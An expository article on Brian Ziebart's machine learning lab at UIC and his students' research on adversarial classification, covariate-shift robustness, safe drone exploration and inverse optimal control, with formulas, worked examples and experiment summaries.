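# Brian Ziebart's doctoral students at the University of Illinois Chicago and their work on robust prediction, imitation and fairness

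## The group, its students and the classification method they built

Brian Ziebart is a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), where he leads the Purposeful Prediction Lab, a machine learning group. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2010. His best-known contribution is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring the goals behind observed behaviour. On his undated UIC staff page, *Brian Ziebart*, he describes two lines of research, which are forecasting what people will do, for use in robots and vehicle navigation, and adversarial prediction. In adversarial prediction, a predictor is trained against an imagined opponent who picks the worst label probabilities that still match chosen statistics of the training data. "Adversarial" refers to this opponent, not to hackers or doctored images. Eight of Ziebart's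 doctoral students worked on these lines, covering classification, prediction on unfamiliar inputs, imitation of people and fair decision-making.

Part of the group's funding came from an AI safety grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In 2015 the institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants for the programme, which Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists a recommended $134,247 for Ziebart's project, "Towards Safer Inductive Learning". In his summary, which appears in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Ziebart wrote that people faced with a question far from their experience tend to say "I don't know", whereas statistical models often become more confident. He proposed starting from the pessimistic question of how bad future data could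 be while still agreeing with past observations, rather than patching existing methods. The plan dealt with mistakes of unequal severity and with covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between training and use.

The group's fullest account of its classification method came three years later, in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018). The paper acknowledges the institute's grant and one from the US National Science Foundation. Four of the eight students are co-authors, and the title page lists where they worked at the time. *Mathew Monfort Resume* dates Monfort's years in the lab from August 2012 to August 2016 and then lists research at MIT.

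| Student | Main subject in the group | Thesis | Documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anqi Liu | Unfamiliar inputs | Not established | California Institute of Technology (2018) |
| Rizal Fathony | Surrogate losses for classification | *Performance-Aligned Learning Algorithms with Statistical Guarantees*; year not established | Carnegie Mellon University (2018) |
| Kaiser Asif | Cost-sensitive classification | Not established | Conversant LLC (2018) |
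| Mathew Monfort | Learning from demonstrations | 2017 on the title page, 2016 on his résumé | Research at MIT (undated résumé) |
| Xiangli Chen | Learning from demonstrations | Not established | Not established |
| Sima Behpour | Object detection | Not established | University of Pennsylvania (2018) |
| Ashkan Rezaei | Fairness | Not established | Not established |
| Omid Memarrast | Fairness | Not established | Not established |

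### The trouble with counting mistakes

A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. The obvious way to judge it is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is hard to train on because a small change to the classifier's weights usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, and otherwise makes it jump, so there is no slope to guide the training algorithm. Finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

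Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, an easily minimised function that stands in for the error they care about. The support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the hinge loss, which falls steadily as the right label's score rises and reaches zero once that label leads by a fixed margin. With two labels, the hinge loss is Fisher consistent, meaning that minimising it gives the best possible decisions under the real loss if data is unlimited and the features are flexible enough.

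With three or more labels, the guarantee can easily fail. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer's version of the hinge compares the correct label only with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that, for some input, label 1 is correct 40% of the time and labels 2 and 3 are correct 30% of the time each, so label 1 is the best choice. If all three scores are equal, the expected Crammer-Singer loss is 1. If label 1 leads by one point, it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Minimising the expected loss therefore produces a tie, which doesn't show which label to choose. An older version by Jason Weston and Chris Watkins, which adds up the penalties for all the wrong labels, is also inconsistent.

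Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba did find a consistent version. Their loss pushes every wrong label's score below a fixed level without comparing it with the right label's score, which often leads to poor accuracy when the data have few features. So before the UIC work, the hinge losses that performed well all lacked the consistency guarantee.

### Keeping the loss and doubting the labels

Adversarial prediction keeps the real loss and treats the training labels as uncertain, whereas the usual surrogate methods take the training data as given and replace the loss with a smoother one.

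The designer first makes a table that gives the loss for each pair of predicted and true labels. Asif, Xing and colleagues had developed this approach in *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2015) for tasks where some mistakes are worse than others. For zero-one loss, the table has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. For ordered labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good", the loss can be the number of steps between the predicted and true labels.

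The method also uses features, which are numbers computed from an input together with a label. In grading wine, one feature might be the wine's acidity if the label is "good" and zero otherwise. The average of that feature over the training set reflects how acidity and good grades are related.

These averages are what restrains the opponent. The opponent may assign any label probabilities to the training inputs, as long as they reproduce the average feature values seen in the training data. This rule is moment matching. The predictor chooses its own label probabilities to keep the expected loss as low as possible against the worst such opponent:

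$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{\check P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(\hat Y,\check Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X,\check Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X,Y)\big]$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the predictor's label, $\check Y$ the opponent's, $Y$ the recorded one, and $\phi$ the list of features.

This is one large game because the averages tie all the training inputs together. Fathony and colleagues split it up by using the dual problem, which attaches a weight to each feature and moves the matching rule into the objective. With the weights fixed, every training example becomes a separate small game, in which the score $f_j$ of label $j$ is the weighted sum of that label's features. Training adjusts the weights. The dual objective is convex (bowl-shaped), so gradient methods reach the global optimum even though the loss in the original game is neither convex nor continuous.

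The value of each small game is the adversarial surrogate loss. For an arbitrary cost table it takes a linear program to compute, with a running time that grows at worst as the number of labels to the power 3.5. For zero-one loss there is a formula:

$$\text{AL}(f,y)=\max_{S\neq\emptyset}\ \frac{\sum_{j\in S}(f_j-f_y)+|S|-1}{|S|}$$

The true label is $y$, and $S$ is the set of labels over which the opponent spreads its probability evenly. There are $2^k-1$ such sets for $k$ labels, but an algorithm can avoid trying them all by sorting the labels by score and adding them one at a time until the value starts to fall.

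In an example with three labels, the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, and label 2 is the true one. The set containing only label 1 gives 0.4. Adding label 2 gives (0.4 + 0 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and adding label 3 gives (0.4 + 0 − 1.1 + 2)/3, or about 0.43. The loss is the largest of these values, 0.7. The predictor's best strategy is to answer label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 2 with probability 0.3, so its chance of being wrong is also 0.7. The Crammer-Singer hinge for the same scores is 1 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is more than the loss of 1 for a mistake. The adversarial surrogate can also exceed 1, but only when a wrong label is far ahead. If label 1 led label 2 by 1.5, the surrogate would be 1.5 and the hinge 2.5.

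On the earlier 40-30-30 input, minimising the adversarial surrogate leads to the right decision. Equal scores give an expected loss of two thirds, while a one-point lead for label 1 lowers it to 0.6, the lowest achievable error rate on that input. Fathony and colleagues prove Fisher consistency for every loss function that gives the right answer a strictly lower loss than any wrong one, provided a single label is best. When several labels tie for best, some minimisers of the surrogate still give optimal decisions, but for certain loss functions other minimisers do not.

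They also derive a version for classifiers that may decline to answer, at a fixed penalty of at most one half. The classifier gives the top label if its score leads the runner-up's by at least 0.5, and otherwise abstains. The size of the penalty affects how training sets the scores but not the threshold. With scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, for example, the classifier would abstain because the lead is only 0.4. Within the classification work, this version is the closest to the "I don't know" of Ziebart's grant proposal.

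### How well it worked

For plain zero-one loss, Fathony and colleagues compared their classifier with the three hinge extensions on twelve public data sets, which had between 74 and 4,435 training examples. They tuned each method by cross-validation and averaged its accuracy over 20 random splits into training and test data. They ran the comparison twice, once with the original features and once with a Gaussian kernel, which lets a classifier use a much richer set of features without computing each one. "Best or tied" counts the data sets on which no other method did significantly better.

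| Method | Fisher consistent | Accuracy, original features | Best or tied | Accuracy, Gaussian kernel | Best or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Yes | 81.59% | 9 of 12 | 85.14% | 9 of 12 |
| Crammer-Singer | No | 81.25% | 8 of 12 | 85.00% | 7 of 12 |
| Weston-Watkins | No | 81.02% | 7 of 12 | 84.82% | 7 of 12 |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba | Yes | 68.80% | 0 of 12 | 84.93% | 8 of 12 |

The 13-point gap to the other consistent method, the Lee-Lin-Wahba loss, needs careful interpretation because Fathony and colleagues picked most of the data sets to show that loss's weakness on data with few features. The lead over Crammer and Singer's method is a third of a percentage point with the original features and less with the kernel. Fisher consistency also assumes rich features, and when the kernel supplies them, all four methods finish within about a third of a point of one another. These results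 are therefore weak evidence that the new method is more accurate, but decent evidence that it offers the consistency guarantee without losing accuracy, a combination that was missing before.

The adversarial method showed a clearer gain on ordered labels, at least with the kernel. Across eight data sets its predictions were off by 0.531 steps on average, compared with 0.566 and 0.574 for two established support vector methods, and it was best or tied on all eight. With the original features, its average error across twelve data sets was 0.613, only slightly below the closest rival's 0.618.

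The abstention experiments reused the twelve data sets from the zero-one comparison and set the penalty for abstaining at 0.5, so a classifier that always abstained would score 0.5. With the original features, the adversarial method averaged 0.186, a Crammer-Singer classifier adapted for abstention averaged 0.207, and a one-versus-all support vector machine, which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, averaged 0.246. With the kernel, they averaged 0.175, 0.200 and 0.255, respectively. All three methods abstained more on noisier data, and some of the methods abstained on more than half of the test cases in the red wine and breast tissue sets.

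### Bounding boxes and F-scores

Behpour applied the idea to object detection, where the answer is a rectangle around an object in an image. Working with Ziebart and Kris Kitani of Carnegie Mellon, she tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Davey (2018) explains the motive in *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, an interview with Ziebart for the Future of Life Institute. Ten people asked to box a man half hidden in a car are likely to draw ten different boxes, so training on a single "correct" box hides real ambiguity. The group added noise to the boxes during training and aimed to predict a box that overlapped a person's box by at least 70%. Davey reports an improvement of "over 16%" on the best-performing method of data augmentation, the common practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples. The figure is hard to interpret because Davey doesn't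 name the measure or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

Fathony next worked on losses that cannot be calculated separately for each example and then added up. The usual example is the F-score, which combines precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds. The value of any one answer therefore depends on all the others. In *AP-Perf*, Fathony and J. Zico Kolter (2020) built a tool that lets a programmer write such a metric in a few lines of code and train a neural network on it directly. The opponent now has to label a whole batch of examples at once, and the number of possible labellings doubles with each example added. Instead of tracking every labelling, Fathony and Kolter track, for each example, the probability that it is positive and the batch contains a given number of positives. They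 tested the tool on tabular data and on image classification.

### Where the protection stops

Under the robustness guarantee in the 2018 paper, the predictor's expected loss cannot exceed the value of the game if the true label probabilities obey the moment-matching rule. How useful this guarantee is depends on the features. If they record only how common each label is, the opponent has so much freedom that the predictor can do no better than always guess the most common label. If they are very rich, the opponent must stay close to the training labels, including their chance patterns, so the worst case differs little from the training data. Averages from a finite sample also rarely equal the true averages, so requiring an exact match would usually exclude the true label probabilities.

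Fathony and colleagues partly address this by penalising large weights during training, which amounts to letting the opponent miss the training averages by a little. Their kernel method makes rich features computationally practical, but choosing how rich they should be still requires judgement and cross-validation.

A stricter limit is that the guarantee covers only inputs distributed like those in the training set. The opponent in this game changes only labels, never inputs. In his interview with Davey, Ziebart describes an image detector that is trained on daytime images and keeps making "strong predictions that are just inaccurate" when used at night. This is the covariate shift problem from the grant proposal, which Liu worked on, and the classification method does not solve it by itself. The guarantee also does not cover images deliberately altered to fool a classifier. Fathony and colleagues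 do not address this point. They plan to extend the method to more general losses and to settings such as active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled.

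## Predicting on unfamiliar inputs and exploring safely

Anqi Liu's doctoral work extended the prediction game to inputs unlike those in the training set. Liu (2016), in *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*, gives the example of researchers who want to predict a disease across many regions but cannot collect patient data in some of them. The patients in the training set may then differ, for example in age, from those the model is used on. This is a case of covariate shift because only the mix of inputs changes, while what a given brain image implies about the disease stays the same.

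### Why reweighting is unstable

The usual remedy weights each training example by how common its input is in use divided by how common it was in training, so under-represented patients count for more. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted training loss also minimises the loss in use, provided that every input seen in use could also have appeared in training.

The weights can make predictions unreliable when data is limited. Suppose that 2 of the 100 patients in a study are over 80, but half of the patients the model will be used on are. Each of the two gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each of the other 98 gets about 0.51, so two people account for half of the total weight. If both had unusual outcomes, the model would treat those outcomes as typical of everyone over 80. A second study with two different elderly patients could lead to the opposite predictions, and the model might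 be just as confident in them.

Liu and Ziebart (2014) add a theoretical objection to reweighting in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. The known error guarantees require the weights to have a finite average over the inputs the model meets in use. This condition can fail even when the training inputs and the inputs in use both follow bell curves, if the curve for the inputs in use has fatter tails.

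### Less confidence where evidence is thin

Liu and Ziebart kept the moment-matching rule, which still applies to the training inputs, but made the predictor pay for its errors on the inputs met in use:

$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{\check P}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\text{use}}\big[-\log \hat P(\check Y\mid X)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\text{train}}\big[\phi(X,\check Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\phi(X,Y)\big]$$

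The loss here is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the correct label. In base 2, the loss is 1 for a fifty-fifty guess and 6.6 when the predictor gave the correct label only a 1% chance, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

Where an input is common in use but was rare in training, the opponent has almost a free hand, because labels there barely affect the training averages. The predictor's safest answer is then close to fifty-fifty. The solution of the game has this form:

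$$\hat P(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{use}}(x)}\ \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right)$$

The fraction is the density ratio, and $\theta\cdot\phi$ is the label's score, as before. Take two labels whose scores differ by 2. At a density ratio of 1, the predictor gives the leading label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. At a ratio of 0.1, the exponent shrinks to −0.2 and the probability falls to 0.55. At a ratio of zero, the probability is one half. At a ratio of 3, where the training set over-represents the input, the probability rises to 0.998.

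Once training has fixed the weights, the density ratio changes the predictor's confidence but not how it ranks the labels, so it does little for someone who needs only the top label. It is useful when the confidence guides a decision, such as whether to pay for another label or let a drone try a faster landing.

Training needs no labels from where the model will be used, but it does need unlabelled inputs from there, or some other knowledge of them, to estimate the density ratio. At each step the algorithm compares the average feature values in the training data with the averages its current predictions imply for the same inputs, then adjusts the weights by the difference. This reaches the global optimum, as in the classification method. Liu and Ziebart also prove that reweighting is a special case of their method that assumes the reweighted training averages hold exactly where the model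 is used.

They tested the classifier on four public data sets with between 958 and 12,960 examples, drawing 50 deliberately biased training samples from each. The robust classifier's average log loss was significantly below 1, the log loss of a fifty-fifty guess, on all four. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities, was significantly worse than 1 on three sets in both its plain and reweighted forms, even with heavy penalties on large weights. On the fourth, which concerns nursery-school applications, both forms beat the robust classifier because the patterns they had extrapolated held. Doing better than a fifty-fifty guess is a weak test, and the bias was artificial, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that ordinary methods can be badly overconfident under large shifts and that the robust classifier usually isn't.

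Xiangli Chen, Mathew Monfort, Liu and Ziebart extended the approach to regression, where the answer is a number, in *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016). In the version that Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, later applied to drones, the designer supplies a base distribution, usually a broad bell curve, as the fallback guess. The prediction multiplies this curve by the same kind of exponential term. With suitable features, the result is another bell curve with variance

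$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2+2\,r(x)\,\theta_y}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the fallback variance, $r(x)$ the density ratio and $\theta_y$ a weight learned in training. If the fallback variance is 1 and the weight is 2, the variance is 0.2 at a ratio of 1, 0.71 at a ratio of 0.1 and 1 at a ratio of zero. The predicted mean moves back towards the fallback guess in the same way.

### Asking for the right labels

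Active learning saves money when each label requires a procedure such as an invasive medical test. It deliberately selects the examples predicted to be most useful instead of a representative sample, so it creates its own covariate shift.

The most common rule in active learning is to request a label for the example whose predicted label is least certain. *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) shows how this rule can fail with logistic regression. After two misleading labels, the model misplaces the boundary between the classes. Its least certain predictions all lie along that boundary, so the rule keeps selecting examples there, while the model's predictions stay confident and wrong in regions without labels. The robust classifier's predictions are least certain where labels are scarce, so the same rule selects examples from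 those regions.

A theoretical argument also supports the combination. If the true label probabilities obey the moment-matching rule, the classifier's average uncertainty over the whole data set is an upper limit on its log loss, so reducing the uncertainty lowers the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss itself also falls efficiently, which is a slightly stronger claim than the limit alone justifies.

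Their experiment used four data sets of 150 to 1,372 examples, covering irises, wheat seeds, banknotes and *E. coli* proteins. They split each set at random 30 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and tracked each learner through its first 20 labels. Six learners combined an ordinary, reweighted or robust classifier with one of two ways of choosing examples to label, by uncertainty or at random. A seventh used the robust classifier but chose examples by density ratio alone. On irises and seeds, the ordinary and reweighted active learners had significantly higher log loss than learners that chose examples at random at all 20 steps. On banknotes, they were worse for the first 10. The robust active learner's log loss was below 1, the loss from a fifty-fifty guess, from the start. Liu and colleagues report that it matched or beat every other method on log loss.

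It also had the lowest error rate at almost every stage, even though it was trained to minimise log loss rather than errors. Ordinary assumptions again held for *E. coli*, where the ordinary and reweighted classifiers did better than the robust one with 20 random labels. These data sets are small and easy, with at most eight input variables, so the results are weak evidence about harder problems.

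### Bad ratios and too much caution

The method depends heavily on the density ratio, which can't be observed directly. In the two-label example, mistaking a ratio of 0.1 for a ratio of 1 raises the confidence from 0.55 to 0.88 with no extra evidence. In their active learning paper, Liu and colleagues describe the possible errors. If the estimated training density fits the labelled examples too closely, the classifier is needlessly uncertain everywhere else. If the estimate spreads too widely, the guarantee is unlikely to hold. If the density of inputs in use is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the inputs that actually occur.

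In 2014 Liu and Ziebart capped the ratios. For active learning, where the full pool of inputs is known, the researchers gave every example in the pool equal density, so they had to estimate only the density of the labelled ones. In her 2016 summary, Liu still listed better ways to obtain the ratio as future work. By 2017 she and Ziebart were training a logistic regression model to tell training inputs from test inputs. If there are equal numbers of each and the model gives an input a 20% chance of being a training input, that input's ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

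The other main failure is excessive caution when there are many input variables. With more variables, it is easier to find a combination that separates the inputs a model was trained on from those it is used on. The density ratio then falls close to zero over much of the input space, and the predictions become nearly uniform. In slides from January 2017, Ziebart listed effective active learning in high dimensions as an open question.

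Richer features of the same inputs have the opposite effect, because each additional average restricts the opponent further. In 2014 Liu and Ziebart showed that adding squares and products of the inputs made the classifier more certain in regions that mattered. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017), by Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, used kernels to supply many more features. This helps when the opponent has too few constraints, but it does not raise a near-zero density ratio.

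Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, addressed the ratio itself by letting the designer choose a "generalization distribution", the range of inputs over which the training averages should hold. Setting it equal to the training distribution gives the cautious classifier, setting it equal to the distribution in use gives reweighting, and choices in between give a compromise between the two.

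Feature views are one way to choose that compromise. A view is a group of input variables, such as the French text of a document available in two languages. If the designer believes that a view's relationship to the label will hold on unfamiliar inputs, the formula scales that view's score by the density ratio for its own variables instead of the ratio for all variables. If the overall ratio is 0.1 but the ratio for one well-covered variable is 0.8, a score difference of 2 from that variable gives a confidence of 0.83 instead of 0.55. However, the opponent must then match averages computed from reweighted examples for that view, which brings back some of the instability of reweighting.

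Liu and Ziebart compared log loss, where lower is better, on four public data sets, with 30 biased draws of 100 training and 100 test examples from each. They also sorted documents into six categories after replacing one of the two training languages with another, using 500 examples for training and 500 for testing.

| Task | Logistic regression | Reweighted | Robust | Robust with views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
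| Seed | 1.385 | 1.299 | 1.105 | 1.039 |
| Vertebral | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.577 |
| Vehicle | 2.82 | 2.59 | 1.82 | 1.68 |
| Spam | 1.981 | 0.969 | 1.804 | 0.853 |
| English and French to German and French | 11.04 | 10.39 | 2.44 | 1.88 |
| English and German to French and German | 6.53 | 6.15 | 2.38 | 1.69 |
| Italian and German to French and German | 8.40 | 7.59 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| English and Italian to German and Italian | 12.72 | 8.31 | 2.54 | 1.94 |

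On the language tasks, the ordinary methods did far worse than guessing uniformly among the six categories, which gives a log loss of about 2.58 bits. The original robust classifier avoided such large losses mostly by guessing almost uniformly itself, so its predictions were not very informative. The version with views made better use of the shared language. On spam, the original robust classifier's log loss was 1.804 bits, worse than the 1 bit from guessing uniformly between the two classes. The theory rules out such a result when the ratios and training averages are accurate, so estimation errors probably caused it.

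The 2017 paper also replaced log loss with zero-one loss. The resulting classifier was 75.7% accurate on the spam data, compared with 71.1% for the adversarial classifier that ignores the shift and 72.4% for a support vector machine. It was also the most accurate on the vertebral, vehicle and seeds data, though its lead on seeds was not significant. The support vector machine had the same accuracy to three decimals with and without reweighting on every dataset, so the comparison is poor evidence about reweighting for zero-one loss.

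### Turning error bounds into flight limits

Liu moved to the California Institute of Technology as a postdoctoral researcher with Yisong Yue and Anima Anandkumar. There she and her colleagues applied robust regression to safe exploration, the problem of collecting data from a machine without letting it crash. When a drone lands fast, the air near the ground affects it in ways that standard physics models describe poorly. Learning those effects requires fast landings, which are dangerous until the drone's controller can account for the effects.

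Unlike the hospital in the medical example, an exploring drone can control its own covariate shift. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest ratio of how often an input occurs on the planned path to how often it occurs in the data so far. A path close to earlier flights therefore has a tighter bound.

The controller combines known physics with a learned estimate of the remaining force. If that estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_m$, the distance between the planned and actual paths shrinks over time to at most $\gamma\,\epsilon_m$, where $\gamma$ depends on the machine's inertia and the controller's settings. This bound defines a tube around the planned path, and the controller may follow the path only if the whole tube is safe.

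In the pendulum test, the angle had to stay below 1.5. If the tube had a radius of 0.6, a planned swing of 0.8 would pass because it could reach at most 1.4, but a swing of 1.0 would fail because it could reach 1.6. Among the paths that pass, the algorithm picks the most ambitious one, runs it, adds the new measurements to the training data and fits the model again. More data usually narrows the tube, which allows more ambitious paths in the next round.

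The tests were simulations of a pendulum in wind and of a landing drone. The drone simulator modeled the ground effect with a neural network trained on real flight data. In both tests, the algorithm began with gentle movements and progressed to more aggressive ones without leaving the safe region, and the pendulum's tracking error fell from round to round. The drone also reached shorter landing times than it did with versions of the algorithm based on Gaussian processes, the usual tool for this job, with either of two standard kernels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a good kernel for the ground effect.

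The safety claim is weaker in the experiments than in the theorems. The proved bound is hard to evaluate, so the algorithm replaces $\epsilon_m$ with the largest predicted standard deviation on the path times a chosen number, which was 0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone. Even if the predicted bell curve were exactly right, the error at the most uncertain point would exceed that margin about 62% of the time for the pendulum and 32% for the drone. The simulated runs stayed safe, perhaps because the predicted spread or the tube was wider than necessary. A real drone would need a larger multiplier, which would slow exploration. The first flight depends entirely on the designer's fallback guess because there are no data yet.

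### Conformal prediction and later research

Liu is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, where part of her research uses conformal prediction, a technique that puts a range around a model's answer and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. In the simplest version, a researcher measures the model's errors on examples kept out of training, finds the margin that covers about 90% of them and applies it to new predictions. The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones. *JAWS* (2022) relaxes this condition for covariate shift. The method refits the model with each training example left out in turn, records the error on that example and weights the errors by how much more common such inputs are in use than in training. When the target is 90%, the method is proven to cover at least 80%. The theorem also requires that any input met in use could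 have occurred in training, a condition the Chicago classifier avoids by falling back to a uniform guess. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) shows that such guarantees also exist beyond covariate shift, though the resulting range may be too wide to be useful.

Conformal prediction shares the Chicago method's aim and, in *JAWS*, its reliance on density ratios, but it has no opponent choosing labels. It can also be applied to a model that someone else has trained, whereas the Chicago method determines how the model is trained. The Caltech work on safe exploration uses the Chicago game directly, as do the group's work on fairness under covariate shift and later research on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new decision rule would perform from records of an old one. Liu presents the early theory, safe exploration and domain adaptation as one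 line of work on an undated project page, *Distributionally Robust Learning under Covariate Shift*.

Liu's more recent papers have moved further from that line of work. The newest on her website, "Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits", is a 2025 conference paper about choosing actions when the only feedback is the reward for the action taken. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, a rule that favours actions whose reward could plausibly be high. This optimism about the unknown is almost the reverse of the Chicago approach. Her news list also includes 2024 papers on uncertainty under distribution shift and on surgical robots.

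Liu has also explained why she cares about existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that threaten humanity's future. In an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Anqi Liu* page, she writes that AI already affects people profoundly but is not robust to changing data, "cannot provide accurate and honest uncertainty estimates" and ignores human preferences and values. She cites the covariate shift work as an example of relevant research, followed by newer projects on calibration and conformal prediction. Her argument in the statement is based on reliability problems that AI systems already have, and she does not discuss extinction or loss of control.

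Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists her as a grantee of its Science of Trustworthy AI programme on an undated page titled *Anqi Liu*. According to UT Austin, the programme supports technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI systems. A search found no public record of the project's title, the grant amount or the award date.

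## Learning from human demonstrations

Mathew Monfort and Xiangli Chen worked mainly on Ziebart's other line of research, forecasting what people will do. A program can learn a task from human demonstrations in two ways. Behavioural cloning copies the action a person took in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the students' papers usually call inverse optimal control, infers the costs or rewards that explain those actions and then plans with them. In his doctoral thesis, *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control* (2017), Monfort argues that inferred costs typically generalise to new problems far better than copied behaviour. If a road closes, for example, a program that has inferred what drivers dislike can plan another route, while one that only copied their turns may have no example to follow.

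### Costs that explain choices

Many different costs can explain the same behaviour, and people rarely do a task the same way twice. Ziebart's maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, handles both problems by choosing the most uncertain distribution over behaviour that still reproduces the average feature totals in the demonstrations. The features describe each step, such as its length, and a path's cost is a weighted sum of its feature totals. When actions have predictable results, a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost:

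$$P(\text{path})=\frac{e^{-\text{cost}(\text{path})}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}}e^{-\text{cost}}}$$

If two routes have costs of 2 and 3, their weights are e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻³ = 0.050, so the model predicts that people choose the first 73% of the time and the second 27%.

Suppose these routes are 2 km and 3 km long and the cost is 1 per kilometre. The model predicts an average trip of 2.27 km. If real drivers take the shorter route 90% of the time, their average is 2.1 km. The training algorithm therefore raises the cost to about 2.2 per kilometre, where the two averages match.

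The expensive part is computing the predicted average, which depends on every possible path. Listing the paths is hopeless in a large problem, so the standard algorithm instead gives each state $s$ a softened cost-to-go, which combines the costs of all the ways to reach the goal from there:

$$h(s)=-\log\sum_{s'}e^{-(\text{cost}(s,s')+h(s'))}$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the possible next states. An ordinary route planner would keep only the lowest-cost option, which has a cost of 2 in the example. The softened cost is 1.69 because the second route counts too. Every change to the weights changes these values across the whole graph, so the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again at every training step.

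### Searching only the likely paths

Monfort's SoftStar algorithm reduces this work by adapting A*, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route. A* adds the cost of reaching a state to a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost and must never overestimate it. It explores the states with the lowest totals first and stops once no unexplored route could beat the best one found.

SoftStar can't discard every inferior route, because each has some probability. It stops when the unexplored routes together could add only a little weight. Suppose it has found the route with cost 2, and the heuristic shows that all other routes have a combined softened cost of at least 5. Their total weight is then at most e⁻⁵, or 0.007, compared with 0.135 for the known route, so ignoring them misses less than 5% of the probability. A second pass, backwards through the explored states, computes the feature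 averages for training.

On an artificial graph with 20,000 states, SoftStar took over 26 minutes without a heuristic and about one second with a heuristic equal to at least 75% of the true remaining cost. Monfort made these heuristics by scaling down the true cost, which a real user would not know, so one second is what a very good heuristic could achieve.

The handwriting and soccer tests used heuristics that didn't require knowing the answer. In the handwriting test, the model predicted the order and direction of pen strokes in Latin letters. Each state includes the lines the writer has already drawn, so one letter K with 15 line segments has about 9.47 million states. In the soccer test, the model predicted what the player with the ball would do and where the ball would go, on a pitch divided into 5-by-4-metre cells.

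| | Handwriting | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 400 characters | 20,337 possessions from 92 games |
| Test examples | 52 characters | 230 possessions from one game |
| Possible states | 9.47 million for the K | 2.05 million |
| Passes through the training data | 10 | 25 |
| SoftStar training time | About 5 hours | About 12 hours |
| Heuristic-guided sampling | About 9 hours | About 17 hours |
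| Earlier approximate maximum-entropy method | About 10 hours | About 20 hours |

SoftStar's log loss on the test examples also fell faster with each pass. The learned costs were plausible, with writers preferring to start at the top left, keep the pen down and turn smoothly, and soccer players preferring close shots from in front of the goal and crosses from the sides. The results are good evidence that SoftStar makes training faster, but the soccer model was tested on only one game, which is little evidence of how well it would predict other teams. All the rival methods computed the same kind of model as SoftStar, so these comparisons do not test the claim that inferred costs generalise better than copied actions.

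The error guarantee for soccer also depends on the questionable assumption that the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Monfort describes the heuristic, which treats the next action as the end of the possession, as guaranteed to meet this condition. However, a softened cost can fall below zero when there are many options. If each of the model's 1,433 possible actions led straight to the goal at a cost of 7, the softened cost would be 7 − ln 1,433, or about −0.27. Where later states have negative costs like this, the heuristic can be too high and the error bound can fail.

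### Predicting where a hand is going

After training, SoftStar took an average of about 12 seconds for a test character and 21 seconds for a soccer example, which is too slow for a robot working beside a person. For that setting, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart used inverse linear-quadratic regulation, which replaces the search with a formula.

The method describes a hand by its position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise, and that costs are quadratic. Under these assumptions, the sum over all possible actions can be computed exactly, and the predicted action is normally distributed. Each time step needs only a fixed number of small matrix operations. One set of learned costs describes how people move during an activity, and another penalises ending far from the target.

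To predict intent, the program computes how likely the movement so far would be for each combination of activity, target and duration. It multiplies that likelihood by a prior probability based on the distance to each target and the person's two previous activities. If reaching for a cup and reaching for a box have equal priors, but the movement is four times as likely for the cup, the cup's probability becomes 80%.

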